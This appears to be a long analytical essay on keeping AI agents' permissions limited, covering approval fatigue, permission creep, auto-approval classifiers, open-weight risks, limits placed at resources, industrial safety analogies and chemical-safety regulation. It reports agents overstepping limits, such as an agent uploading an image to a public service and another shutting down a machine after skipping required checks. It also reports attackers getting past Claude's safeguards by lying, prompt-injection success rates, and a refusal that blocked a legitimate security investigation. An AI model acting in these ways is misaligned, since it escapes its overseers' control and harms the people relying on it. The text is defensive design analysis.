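Suppose that an agent with its approvals turned off causes a serious accident once every two years on average, at random times. The chance that a user gets through the first six months without one is

e^(−0.5/2) ≈ 0.78

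Nearly four users in five will therefore turn approvals off, see nothing go wrong for half a year and conclude that the approvals were a waste of time. Their colleagues will hear mostly from them. (The accident rate is invented, but the effect is the same for any rare accident.)

Companies have a similar problem because they can count output more easily than prevented harm. Anthropic reports that among its business customers who have adopted automatic approval, the people who use it submit about 25% more proposed code changes. They may have been more productive to begin with, and more changes don't necessarily mean better software. Still, managers can cite that figure, and they seldom have a comparable one for the harm that limits prevented, such as deleted databases.

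### Permission creep

Some limits disappear because people add access and never remove it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. Its user asks for a summary of the open issues in one project, which requires two read-only tools. But if the user logs it in with an older kind of access token, the assistant gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every project the user can reach. A narrower token would be safer, but a busy user will probably keep the broad one because the next task might be to fix a bug, and the one after that might involve another project.

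People gave software too much access long before they had AI agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's finding that cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. Unused access usually causes no trouble, so people have little reason to look for it.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) define privilege creep in *CreepScope* as access that an agent still has after the last step that justified it. They replayed 12 scripted workflows and, at every step, counted the abilities the agent no longer needed. The total averaged 26 per workflow when the agent got every ability at the start. It fell to 13 when the agent got each ability only as needed, and the remaining excess came from never taking abilities back.

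Approval fatigue makes users loosen limits faster, because the easiest way to stop a repeated request is to allow it permanently. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules seem to be very broad. Many allow any Python program, for example, which in practice allows nearly anything.

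Parkinson and colleagues propose lending access instead of giving it. An agent would start with very little and borrow more for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner. Each loan would have a price, paid from a budget that refills slowly. The price would depend on the power of the access, multiplied by

1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has. Under Meta's Rule of Two, the forbidden combination has three properties. A session with one of them pays 1.5 times the basic price and a session with two pays three times, while the software refuses the third outright. The model would see these prices when it planned its work and could choose a cheaper route.

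Nobody has tested the whole scheme yet, and a model has no natural reason to save its budget. The expiry date may be the most useful part, because it ends loans that people forget about, while an agent keeps an ordinary permission until someone remembers to revoke it. But if a person has to approve each renewal, shorter loans will produce more requests and more fatigue, so the proposal lets software grant loans within limits the owner sets.

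### Competition from less restricted agents

Gwern's argument that customers prefer agents to tools applies to individual limits too. If two agents are equally clever and one keeps stopping to ask for permission, many people will choose the other. Direct evidence is scarce, since companies seldom announce that they dropped a limit because a rival did.

Instead of moving to a less restricted rival, users can also switch to a less restricted setting in the same product. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses all permission checks. Anthropic says that Gusto, one of its customers, adopted automatic approval because fatigue was pushing its engineers towards that mode. A company that makes its normal mode stricter may therefore drive some users to the mode with no checks.

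Companies compete on safety as well. When Anthropic announced that automatic approval would become the default, it published a comparison with OpenAI's Codex that it had commissioned from an outside firm. None of 720 prompt injection attacks succeeded against three Claude models with automatic approval, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar mode of Codex. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with the checks bypassed, so most of the difference came from the models. OpenAI had released a new version of its mode by the time Anthropic published the results.

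### Automatic approval

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a second model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder without review, because the user can inspect and undo the edits later. For most other actions, a quick check looks for danger, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the quick check flags. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's requests, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something harmful. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to take over.

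An early version of the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. In the later experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. In Yan's experiment, however, automatic review stopped slightly less overreach than people did. The tasks may explain the difference, since a clearly dangerous command is easier to recognise than an ordinary purchase that the user did not want.

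Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These figures exclude unflagged sessions, and people may use the two modes for different work.

Auto mode is probably safer than an inattentive person and less safe than an attentive one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Auto mode replaces a procedural safeguard with an active one in the chemical engineers' ranking. That is usually an improvement, but the agent keeps all its tools. Auto mode also tightens one limit by ignoring rules so broad that they would let almost any command skip the classifier.

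Many users had moved to automatic approval before it was the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Anthropic concludes that they had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, although heavy users may have been more permissive from the start. Interrupting also prevents only the damage an agent hasn't yet done, as Summer Yue found when she ran to her computer to stop her agent.

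The same study covered nearly a million tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, but this is an upper limit, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none. Almost half the calls came from software engineering, where mistakes are unusually easy to undo, so the irreversible share may rise as agents spread to other work.

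Anthropic uses these findings to argue against laws that would require a person to approve every action. The 0.8% figure supports this, because someone who reviewed every request would see only about one irreversible action in 125 and would likely become fatigued. But the figure doesn't justify dropping approval for irreversible actions, which would still number about 8,000 in a million calls.

### What applications let users control

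The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves it to each application to decide how users control tools. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 open-source programs that connect a model to MCP servers. Users can switch servers or tools on and off in 77.2% of them. Only 37.2% can hold a tool call until the user approves it, and 20.0% have neither control. The most common design, found in 40.0% of the programs, keeps a log and lets users switch tools on and off, but runs any enabled tool without asking.

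Majeed and colleagues looked for the programs with 46 GitHub searches, which returned 21,355 projects. They discarded very small projects and those with fewer than ten stars, then had GPT-5 pick out the applications from the roughly 7,000 that remained. A smaller model read selected files from each application and recorded its controls. The researchers checked 30 applications by hand and found that 96.5% of the model's labels were correct.

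The sample leaves out companies' internal tools and commercial products whose code isn't public, such as ChatGPT. It counts each application once, regardless of how many users it has. Nearly a third of the applications are developers' testing tools or background infrastructure, where a request for approval may make little sense. Because the study examined only code, it doesn't show how often people turn approvals off. One application in the sample, 5ire, asks for approval before a tool call but offers "always" as an answer, after which the approval step has no effect.

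In the study, on/off switches were about twice as common as approval steps. This is fairly good news for withholding tools, since a tool that is switched off needs no further attention. But users control the switch and can turn the tool back on as soon as that is convenient. Because the study is a snapshot from June 2026, it doesn't show that developers have loosened their limits over time.

### Guards on machines

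Factories have had the same problem for decades. Many machines have a guard with an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when someone opens the guard. Workers sometimes bypass the interlock, for example by attaching a spare part that makes the switch register an open guard as closed.

*Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a survey by the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), asked 839 people, mostly safety professionals, how common it was for people to defeat machine safeguards between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that safeguards had been defeated on 27.2% of machines, and permanently on 10%. The estimates varied widely, and nobody inspected the machines to verify them. A study published in 2006 gave a figure of about 37%, but it covered only protective devices in metalworking, so we can't tell from the two figures whether the problem has shrunk.

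Workers mostly defeat safeguards when the safeguards get in the way. Respondents most often said this happened during troubleshooting (63.3%), machine setup (52.1%) and repairs (51.1%), all of which require a close view of moving parts. While 45.4% said people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, only 14.9% said so of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches in but otherwise hinder the work less.

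Half the respondents could recall a case in which a superior knew that a safeguard had been defeated. Where managers tolerated the practice, 36.8% of respondents said it had caused an accident, compared with 17.9% elsewhere. Companies that tolerate it may be careless in other ways too, so tolerance may not explain the whole difference. According to EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), defeated safeguards cause roughly 10,000 injuries a year in Germany.

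KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) advises designers to first remove the incentive to defeat a safeguard, then make the safeguard harder to defeat, and then have the machine detect when someone defeats it. In particular, a machine needs a safe way to do every job, including setup and troubleshooting. Otherwise, workers have to defeat a safeguard to do some jobs, and training and penalties will achieve little.

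A coding agent's equivalent of a safe setup mode is a separate development database, like the one Replit introduced, where the agent can make any change without asking. Users who can do most of their work there have less reason to turn off the approvals that protect the live system.

People may be more willing to loosen an agent's limits than to bypass a safety guard on a machine. A worker who bypasses a guard usually risks their own hand, whereas someone who turns off an agent's approval prompts, which takes only a click, may mainly risk other people's data.

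### Is restriction only half the answer?

Engineers at Microsoft have argued against relying too heavily on restrictions. After a year of running their Azure SRE Agent in production to investigate and repair faults in cloud services, they concluded that "restriction is only half the answer". If a person has to approve every meaningful action, they write, that person is still operating the system "one click at a time", and the agent has saved no work. They would rather make more actions safe enough for the agent to take alone.

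In one of their incidents, the agent needed to read a screenshot but had no tool for images, so it found a free text-recognition service on the public internet and uploaded the picture there. This was only a test image, but it could have been a customer's data. Leaving out the image tool had made the agent more dangerous because its network connection was open. A narrow tool for reading images would have removed the reason for the upload, much as a safe setup mode on a machine removes the reason to bypass its guard.

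In the other incident, the agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. When the logging service failed after the third check, the agent recalled a similar case that had turned out well and shut the machine down anyway. It had permission to shut down machines, so narrower credentials could have stopped it only by also blocking the shutdowns it was supposed to carry out.

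This experience supports removing approval steps for actions that are easy to undo and can't affect anything outside a known area, such as archiving a message. Microsoft lets its agent read freely but still requires human approval for every change and blocks deletions. Its engineers are building an automatic check based on the action, its target and the evidence for it, and they describe this as the least settled part of their design.

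Their argument doesn't support opening the network, handing over passwords or restoring the ability to delete. They block outgoing connections by default and keep credentials where the agent can't read them, and they say these limits make greater autonomy possible. Many developers seem comfortable with firm limits too. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give it full administrator rights.

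The argument also doesn't justify giving an agent tools that its job doesn't require. Unlike an approval step, which takes a person's time at every use, a missing tool causes no inconvenience until somebody needs it.

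## Where between the model and the machine does a limit hold best?

Users can loosen only the limits they control, so it matters where a limit sits on the way from the model to the outside world. Suppose the office assistant gets one more job, letting couriers in through the front door, which has an electronic lock connected to the internet. One night a stranger's email misleads the model into asking for the door to open at two in the morning. Several parties could have arranged for something to refuse that request:

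- The model's developer could have trained it to turn down such requests.
- The harness maker could have left out the tool for unlocking doors.
- The tool registry, where the builder looks for tools, could have declined to list one for this lock.
- The maker of the computer's operating system or browser could have provided a way to block connections to the lock company, which the office then switched on.
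- The lock company, which issues the login, could have issued one that only shows whether the door is locked.
- The lock's designers could have made it ignore remote commands outside office hours.

| Where the limit is | Who can remove it | With another model | With another harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Its developer, or anyone with a copy of the model | Gone | Mostly stays |
| Harness | Whoever runs the harness | Stays | Gone |
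| Tool registry | A user who gets the tool elsewhere | Stays | Stays if the harness uses only that registry |
| Operating system or browser | The computer's administrator | Stays | Stays if the harness runs on the same computer and uses the same browser |
| Login | The account's owner or the lock company | Stays | Stays unless the harness has a broader login |
| Lock | The lock's owner | Stays | Stays |

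In general, the closer a limit is to the lock, the harder it is to bypass by swapping software. The office can still change the lock's schedule, but installing a different assistant won't change it.

### When anyone can run the model

Most leading models run on their developers' computers, and customers send them text over the internet. Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the developer of a hosted model can do after release, such as monitor its use, cut off a customer or update the safeguards. The developer can't do any of these things to a downloaded copy. Anyone who has a copy can build it into an agent with any tools they like, possibly without the developer knowing.

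Some safeguards are separate programs that filter a model's inputs or outputs, and anyone running their own copy of the model can leave them out. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain that further training can also undo a model's habit of refusing, and that people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models for this purpose. A developer also can't recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users too much, but it couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month.

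Safeguards in open-weight models are of some use because many users lack the skill or motive to remove them, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. But they offer little protection against a determined attacker.

Closed models don't stay far ahead for long. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute (AISI) found the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. The gap was previously six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the research group's October finding of a six- to seven-month gap. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. A limit that exists only in a closed model can therefore give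 defenders several useful months, but not permanent protection.

A developer can also withhold knowledge by removing certain texts from the training data. Casper and colleagues report that this works fairly well for whole fields of science, where it makes the missing ability harder to restore, though one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. It is less promising when harmful and useful abilities overlap, as in attacking and defending computer networks. The office assistant's case is harder still, because opening the door takes the same skill at two in the morning as at two in the afternoon.

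That overlap also means a model's refusals can hinder defenders. After one of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, Hugging Face wanted to investigate with Anthropic's Opus. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), Opus refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, and Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* identifies that model as GLM-5.2. A model has to guess from text whether it is helping the attacker or the victim. The victim's servers can judge this better because they can check which account a request comes from.

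### Attackers who bring their own tools

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign by what it believes is a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group built its own software around Claude Code and connected it to hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol. Most of the tools were ordinary ones that anyone can download.

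The software divided the campaign into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security companies. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

Leaving hacking tools out of Claude Code would not have prevented this, because the attackers supplied their own. Claude's training was an obstacle, but they got past it by lying. Anthropic's control over its own servers was more effective. Anthropic noticed the sustained activity, banned the accounts as it found them over the next ten days, and warned the affected organisations. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, Anthropic would have had no accounts to ban.

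In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) later studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The espionage group received the highest possible risk score, although it used only 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out because its software let Claude carry out one step after another. Anyone who can program can write such software, and coding agents make it easier.

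*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by September 2026 this way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. Freely available programs now reproduce much of the group's software. Anthropic can see only how people use Claude and chose the most notable cases, so the report doesn't show how common such attacks are.

### The case for limits at the resource

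The organisations the group attacked could not control the model or the harness, but they did control their own networks and logins. This is the best argument for placing a limit at the resource, meaning the account, server or device the agent would act on. If a bank requires two people to approve any payment above £10,000, the rule applies to Claude, to an open-weight model without safeguards and to a dishonest clerk, and the bank doesn't need to know which agents exist.

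A limit at the resource also reduces the risk that an agent will get around it by another route. An agent without a payment tool might pay through a browser or a command line, but the bank still has to process the payment and can enforce the limit there.

Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, reaches a similar conclusion from 45 years in industrial automation. He writes that AI safety tries to make the AI trustworthy, while process safety tries to keep a plant safe when the AI isn't trustworthy. He argues that risk comes from an AI's authority, not its capability. That goes too far, because a more capable model can find uses for its authority that a weaker one would miss. In AISI's cyber tests, Mythos 5 took far more unsanctioned actions than earlier models given the same internet connection. But authority is easier to inspect than capability,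 and a plant's owner can change it without the developer's help.

### The case against

An office with five agents and thirty online services could set its limits in the five agents' harnesses or at the thirty services. Limits in the existing harnesses would not cover an agent added later, nor would limits at the existing services cover a new one. The services also have different owners and differ in what they allow. One may offer a read-only login, while another offers only logins with full access.

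Many older industrial devices carry out any valid command they receive without checking who sent it. Replacing them may be expensive, so the owner has to put something in front of them that checks the sender.

A resource also handles only its own part of what an agent does. If the office assistant reads a contract and then leaks it through a web address, the mail server receives an ordinary request to read mail, and the stranger's website accepts the data. Only something that monitors both steps, such as the harness, can detect the combination. Koelemij describes a similar danger in industrial plants, where a manipulated AI could make a series of small changes that are each acceptable but together use up the safety margin.

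A limit that applies to every caller can also block people who should have access. An office may want to let its staff, but not its AI assistant, unlock the door at night. The lock can enforce that rule only if the assistant has its own login, because an agent that uses its user's login is indistinguishable from the user.

The resource is therefore the best place to block actions that are dangerous regardless of who requests them or what happened before, such as a huge payment or a temperature above a vessel's limit. It is a poor place to stop leaks that depend on a combination of tools, so the builder still has to limit the harness to prevent those, even though that limit won't bind someone who builds another harness.

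### An X-ray laboratory

The Advanced Photon Source, at Argonne National Laboratory, produces X-rays for studying materials. Its staff use AI agents to run some of the instruments, and they describe how to do this safely in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*.

In one session, a scientist showed an agent overview images of a sample with a boundary across it and asked for a detailed scan around the boundary's centre. The agent fitted a line to the boundary, calculated its centre's coordinates and requested one scan there. If the laboratory followed all the paper's recommendations, such a request would have to pass several barriers before reaching the motors.

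1. A gateway between the agent's computer and the control system exposes only a named set of channels. A channel is a single value, such as a motor's position. The agent can't reach any device that isn't on the list.
2. The gateway allows only reading by default. It permits writing only to the channels that the job requires, so the agent might read a hundred values but be able to change three.
3. The control software checks the request against fixed limits on movement, speed, exposure and the rate of commands. It rejects anything outside them before the command reaches the hardware.
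4. Every route to the instrument uses the same lock, whether the command comes from an agent, a script or a person at a screen. Only the lock's current holder can move anything. The lock expires safely if its holder crashes, and an operator can revoke it.
5. The existing machine-protection systems work independently of the agent and can overrule it, as can the operator.

The paper describes the gateway as the most robust place to separate reading from writing, because it works with any harness or script and changes to the agent's code can't remove it. The staff have repeatedly replaced models and harnesses without changing the code that controls the instruments. The agent's own account of events has no authority in this design, so its memory that somebody approved a similar scan last week doesn't count as approval today.

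Some of the software in use falls short of these recommendations. A tool server called BAIT MCP sends every change through a queue that runs one operation at a time, so an agent can't move a motor in the middle of a scan. But commands that people or other programs send directly to the motor bypass the queue. BAIT MCP also leaves human approval to the harness, to avoid having different approval rules on every server. If the harness has no approval step, the agent moves equipment without human review. Replacing the harness could therefore remove this safeguard without anyone noticing, while the queue kept working as before.

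The particle accelerator that supplies all the instruments with X-rays is harder to protect. It has a single control system with a few million channels and no natural way to divide it among agents. Most agent access there is read-only. The software checks each change against a list of allowed channels and a limit for each channel, but it can't yet settle conflicts between two agents on the same equipment. The staff say this has caused no practical difficulty while so few changes are allowed.

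The paper offers engineering advice and experience but doesn't measure how many harmful commands each barrier stops. Its most convincing feature is that several barriers don't require the agent to be clever or well behaved. The accelerator team independently reached a very similar design.

### What AI should not decide in a plant

Official guidance for power stations, waterworks and other industrial sites follows much the same approach. On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, from dams to fire alarms.

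The guidance says that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because it may be unreliable and can make things up. It describes language models as typically belonging in a company's business systems, perhaps working on data exported from the plant. Smaller predictive models, which might look for early signs of a failing pump, typically work closer to the machines.

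CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no standing connection back in. In one of their examples, a system reads plant data and recommends when to take equipment out of service for maintenance, but it cannot stop the equipment. This is a strict form of withholding, although a bad recommendation can still do harm if an engineer follows it.

Where AI does control equipment, the guidance recommends keeping a person involved and having a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. It also warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to take over. Both are good reasons not to make the person the final safeguard.

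Koelemij draws a stricter boundary. He would let AI optimise a process but never let it change the settings that trigger an automatic shutdown, alter the shutdown logic or bypass an independent safeguard. Otherwise a single mistake could both create a dangerous condition and disable the protection against it.

Industrial plants have long used optimisers that their operators couldn't fully check. Rathwell's *Lessons Learned for AI in Plants* describes software from the mid-1970s that proposed petrol blends too complex for even experienced blenders to judge. Engineers didn't need to understand the software's reasoning, because they tested the proposed blends in laboratories and test engines before mixing large volumes.

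However, refusing a command or cutting the power isn't always safe. Rathwell also describes a high-pressure polyethylene reactor from around 1980. If its control software failed, an operator couldn't react fast enough to prevent a release of a kind known to break windows a mile away. But an emergency stop would probably have destroyed the compressor building and killed everyone inside. The engineers instead installed automatic sequences that detected the plant's state and brought it to a safe condition. An independent safeguard on such a machine has to be able to do the same, as well as block unsafe commands.

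The guidance is voluntary, and old equipment makes it harder to follow because much of that equipment lacks standard data formats. Most international technical standards for AI concern office computing, not machinery. Some new equipment comes with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work, so CISA and its partners advise buyers to ask whether the product can run without a continuous connection and to insist on being able to switch the AI features off.

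## Which rules and institutions keep limits in place?

The owner of a lock, a login or a control system can remove the limits they put on it. Chemical plants have a similar problem, because years of alterations can make a safe plant unsafe. Safety laws therefore require companies to review changes in advance and, in some places, to look for hazards they could remove. These rules are decades old, so there is some evidence of what they achieve, while most rules for AI agents are new or voluntary.

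### Reviewing changes before making them

Under a procedure called management of change, a company that wants to alter a plant first writes down what will change and why, works out how the change could affect safety, updates its instructions and training, and gets approval. US law requires this at plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Such a review might have caught the flaws in the temporary pipe at Flixborough.

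A standard exemption from formal review covers "replacement in kind", which means swapping a part for another of the same specification. Plants couldn't operate if every new gasket needed a formal review, but the exemption can preserve an old hazard. On 6 August 2012, a corroded pipe failed at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, and released a cloud of flammable vapour. Nineteen employees escaped from the cloud, and about 15,000 people nearby sought medical treatment over the following weeks. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) concluded that a better analysis could have led Chevron to use a metal that resists this kind of corrosion. An identical new pipe would have counted as a replacement in kind and would have corroded in the same way.

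According to CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, the board asked Contra Costa County, where the refinery stands, to require a search for inherently safer options in every management-of-change review, before major repairs, and after accidents. The county amended its rules in 2014, but after an accident it requires the search only if investigators recommend a major change, so a like-for-like repair could still be made without one. CSB accepted this in 2018, partly because new state rules made companies examine how their existing equipment might corrode or otherwise deteriorate.

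For an agent, the closest equivalent to a replacement in kind is an update that keeps a tool's name, but such an update can still add abilities. Claude's Gmail connector kept its name when it gained the ability to send mail. A change rule for agents should therefore be based on what the agent can do after an update, and it should cover new models as well as new tools. Reviewing every bug fix would cause the same fatigue as approving every command. Builders can avoid much of this reviewing by giving agents read-only logins, which still restrict them after an update.

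### What two local laws achieved

New Jersey requires more than a review of changes. Since 2008, every plant that holds certain highly hazardous substances has had to look for inherently safer technology, decide which options are feasible and report the results. Plants must update the report at least every five years, but they don't have to adopt any of the options. The table combines figures from the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Inherently Safer Technology (IST) Implementation Summary* (2010) and its *Inherently Safer Technology (IST) Implementation Summary/Update* (2022).

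| | August 2008 to January 2010 | 2016 to mid-2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports reviewed | 85 | 91 |
| Plants that adopted or scheduled measures | 41 | 37 |
| Measures adopted or scheduled | 143 | 118 |
| Plants that gave up a regulated substance | 2 | 0 |

The two plants that gave up a substance were waterworks that replaced chlorine with bleach. Another plant stopped storing acetylene in bulk and began making it on site. But many of the other reported measures removed nothing, including leak detectors, warning labels, a closed-circuit television system and foam sprayers that start when a sensor detects flames. These may be worthwhile, but chemical engineers rank them as active or procedural safeguards, not inherent ones. A regulator that asked AI companies to report their "access limits" might likewise receive a long list of monitoring measures.

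PEER, an advocacy group for public employees, criticised the rule because it requires a review but no action. The results partly support this criticism. One refinery identified substitutes for hydrogen fluoride, a chemical that can kill at 30 parts per million, and rejected them as too expensive. But about 40% of plants in the later period still found something to improve, and most were on at least their second review. This supports repeating reviews, although some plants might have made the same improvements without the law.

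Contra Costa County has a stricter law that covers far fewer plants. *Applying Inherently Safer Systems* reports that three accidents there had killed six people, and that more than 20,000 people sought medical attention after one release. The county's ordinance took effect in January 1999. According to *Regulating Inherent Safety*, it was the first in the United States to require plants to make changes based on inherent safety reviews. It applies to four plants, and a matching ordinance in the city of Richmond applies to two more.

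The county believes the law works. Contra Costa Health Services' *Industrial Safety Ordinance Annual Performance Review and Evaluation Report* (2022) states that major accidents have become less severe since 1999, apart from "a few minor irregularities". However, the department that wrote the report also enforces the ordinance, and the 2012 refinery accident happened at a plant covered by Richmond's version of the ordinance. The report also lists changes that plants made, including 14 at the Phillips 66 refinery in the year to June 2021. The county classes four of those 14 as inherent: two replaced chemicals and two removed equipment.

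Serious accidents are too rare for accident counts to show whether such laws work. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded in 2019 that places with these laws had no fewer accidents than the rest of the country. In 2022 it decided that New Jersey's numbers, between zero and two a year in the relevant industries, were too small to support any conclusion. The later view is more convincing, because a state that averages one accident a year will see three or fewer in five years about a quarter of the time even if nothing has improved. Checking whether the hazard is still present is more informative, since a waterworks that keeps no chlorine can't leak it. Similarly, a regulator could count how many agents have had an unnecessary payment tool removed, without waiting for a theft.

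### The federal requirement

EPA has been less consistent than either local government. According to its *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026), EPA issued new accident-prevention requirements in 2017, most of which never took effect, and withdrew or changed some of them in 2019. In 2024 it restored many of them, including the duty to look for safer technology, and it is now trying to remove them again.

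The 2024 rule requires refineries and chemical plants in EPA's strictest category to evaluate safer technology. Plants within a mile of a similar plant, refineries that use hydrogen fluoride in one particular process, and plants with a recent accident must also adopt at least one passive safeguard, or something at least as protective. They have until May 2027 to comply. According to EPA's *Risk Management Program Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention Final Rule*, a coalition including the American Chemistry Council petitioned against the rule in May 2024. EPA denied the petition that December, then announced in March 2025, under a new president, that it would reconsider.

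EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), proposed that February, would drop these duties for existing plants but keep the evaluation for newly built processes and extend it to all industries. EPA argues mainly from cost and evidence. Reportable accidents had already fallen from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. Adopting the safeguards would cost about $169 million a year, while accidents at the affected plants cost about $278 million a year, so the safeguards would have to prevent at least 60% of the damage to pay for themselves. EPA knows of no data suggesting they would. It adds that a new process can bring new hazards, that owners know their plants best, and that EPA can still require changes at individual plants through enforcement.

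Opponents emphasise continuing harm. Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, from an environmental law organisation, counts more than 2,800 incidents at regulated plants since 2004, with 113 deaths. SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a news summary from a society of environmental journalists, reports that releases causing injury or death rose by nearly 50% in recent years. This doesn't necessarily contradict EPA's falling count, since the two may cover different plants and kinds of accident. In *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters*, the Union of Concerned Scientists complains that the proposal closely follows what the industry wanted, and that EPA's own staff had already made the case for the 2024 rule.

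The 2024 rule was aimed at roughly the right places. Only 662 of 11,510 plants fall under the stronger duty, but over ten years they had 91 of the 335 accidents with effects beyond the plant's boundary, about six times as many per plant as elsewhere. EPA points out that most of these accidents happened at plants outside that duty, but this is a weak argument because so many more plants are outside it. EPA's estimate of damage also omits some kinds of harm, and ten years of data are weak evidence about a disaster that might happen once in fifty years. But EPA is right that nobody has shown how much damage the safeguards would prevent.

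The outcome is still open. In its August 2026 article *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, the law firm Spencer Fane reported about 31,000 public comments. It expected a final rule in late 2026 and advised companies to keep complying with the existing requirements until then. If EPA finishes before the deadline for adopting safeguards, companies will no longer have to adopt them.

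EPA's strongest objection, cost, is weak for AI agents. Replacing or modifying a refinery's hydrogen fluoride unit can cost from $50 million to $900 million, whereas removing an agent's tools is cheap. But tools are just as easy to restore, so a repeal would do more damage than it would for refineries. Reviewing only new agents would also make little sense, because existing ones gain tools so easily.

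### When a safety case should lapse

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for aircraft and nuclear plants, and AI developers have begun to do the same. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and classified the claims that such arguments make. Several of their categories concern missing abilities:

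- An actuation-limited claim states that the system can't directly command equipment, such as industrial machinery.
- An access-limited claim states that it can't reach certain networks, data or other resources.
- A tool-use-limited claim states that it can run only approved or sandboxed tools.

All of these claims depend on the software and settings around the model. Lee and colleagues separate them from claims about the model itself, such as that it has learned to refuse certain requests. The distinction is useful because retraining may change what a model refuses, while a new tool can falsify a claim about missing abilities even if the model stays the same.

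The earlier notation makes this precise. Let *T* be the office assistant's tools, R(*T*) the effects it can produce with them, and *e* the effect of sending a contract to a stranger. The safety case claims that

*e* ∉ R(*T*)

If the builder adds a tool *n*, the claim becomes *e* ∉ R(*T* ∪ {*n*}), which doesn't follow from the old claim even if *n* is harmless by itself. A safety case based on "this system cannot do X" should therefore lapse when somebody adds a tool. It should also lapse when the model changes, because a new model may find another way to do X. It need not lapse when a tool is removed, since that can't make a new effect reachable.

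The table applies this to the office assistant with its connection to the front door.

| Claim | Evidence | What should end it |
|---|---|---|
| It can't unlock the door (actuation-limited) | Its login only shows whether the door is locked | A broader login, or new rights for the existing one |
| It can't read files outside one folder (access-limited) | The sandbox settings | Changed settings, or a tool that runs outside the sandbox |
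| It can run only five approved tools (tool-use-limited) | A list of the tools and their versions | A new tool, a new version or a way to install more |

The tool-use claim is the weakest, because five approved tools may still combine into a dangerous ability.

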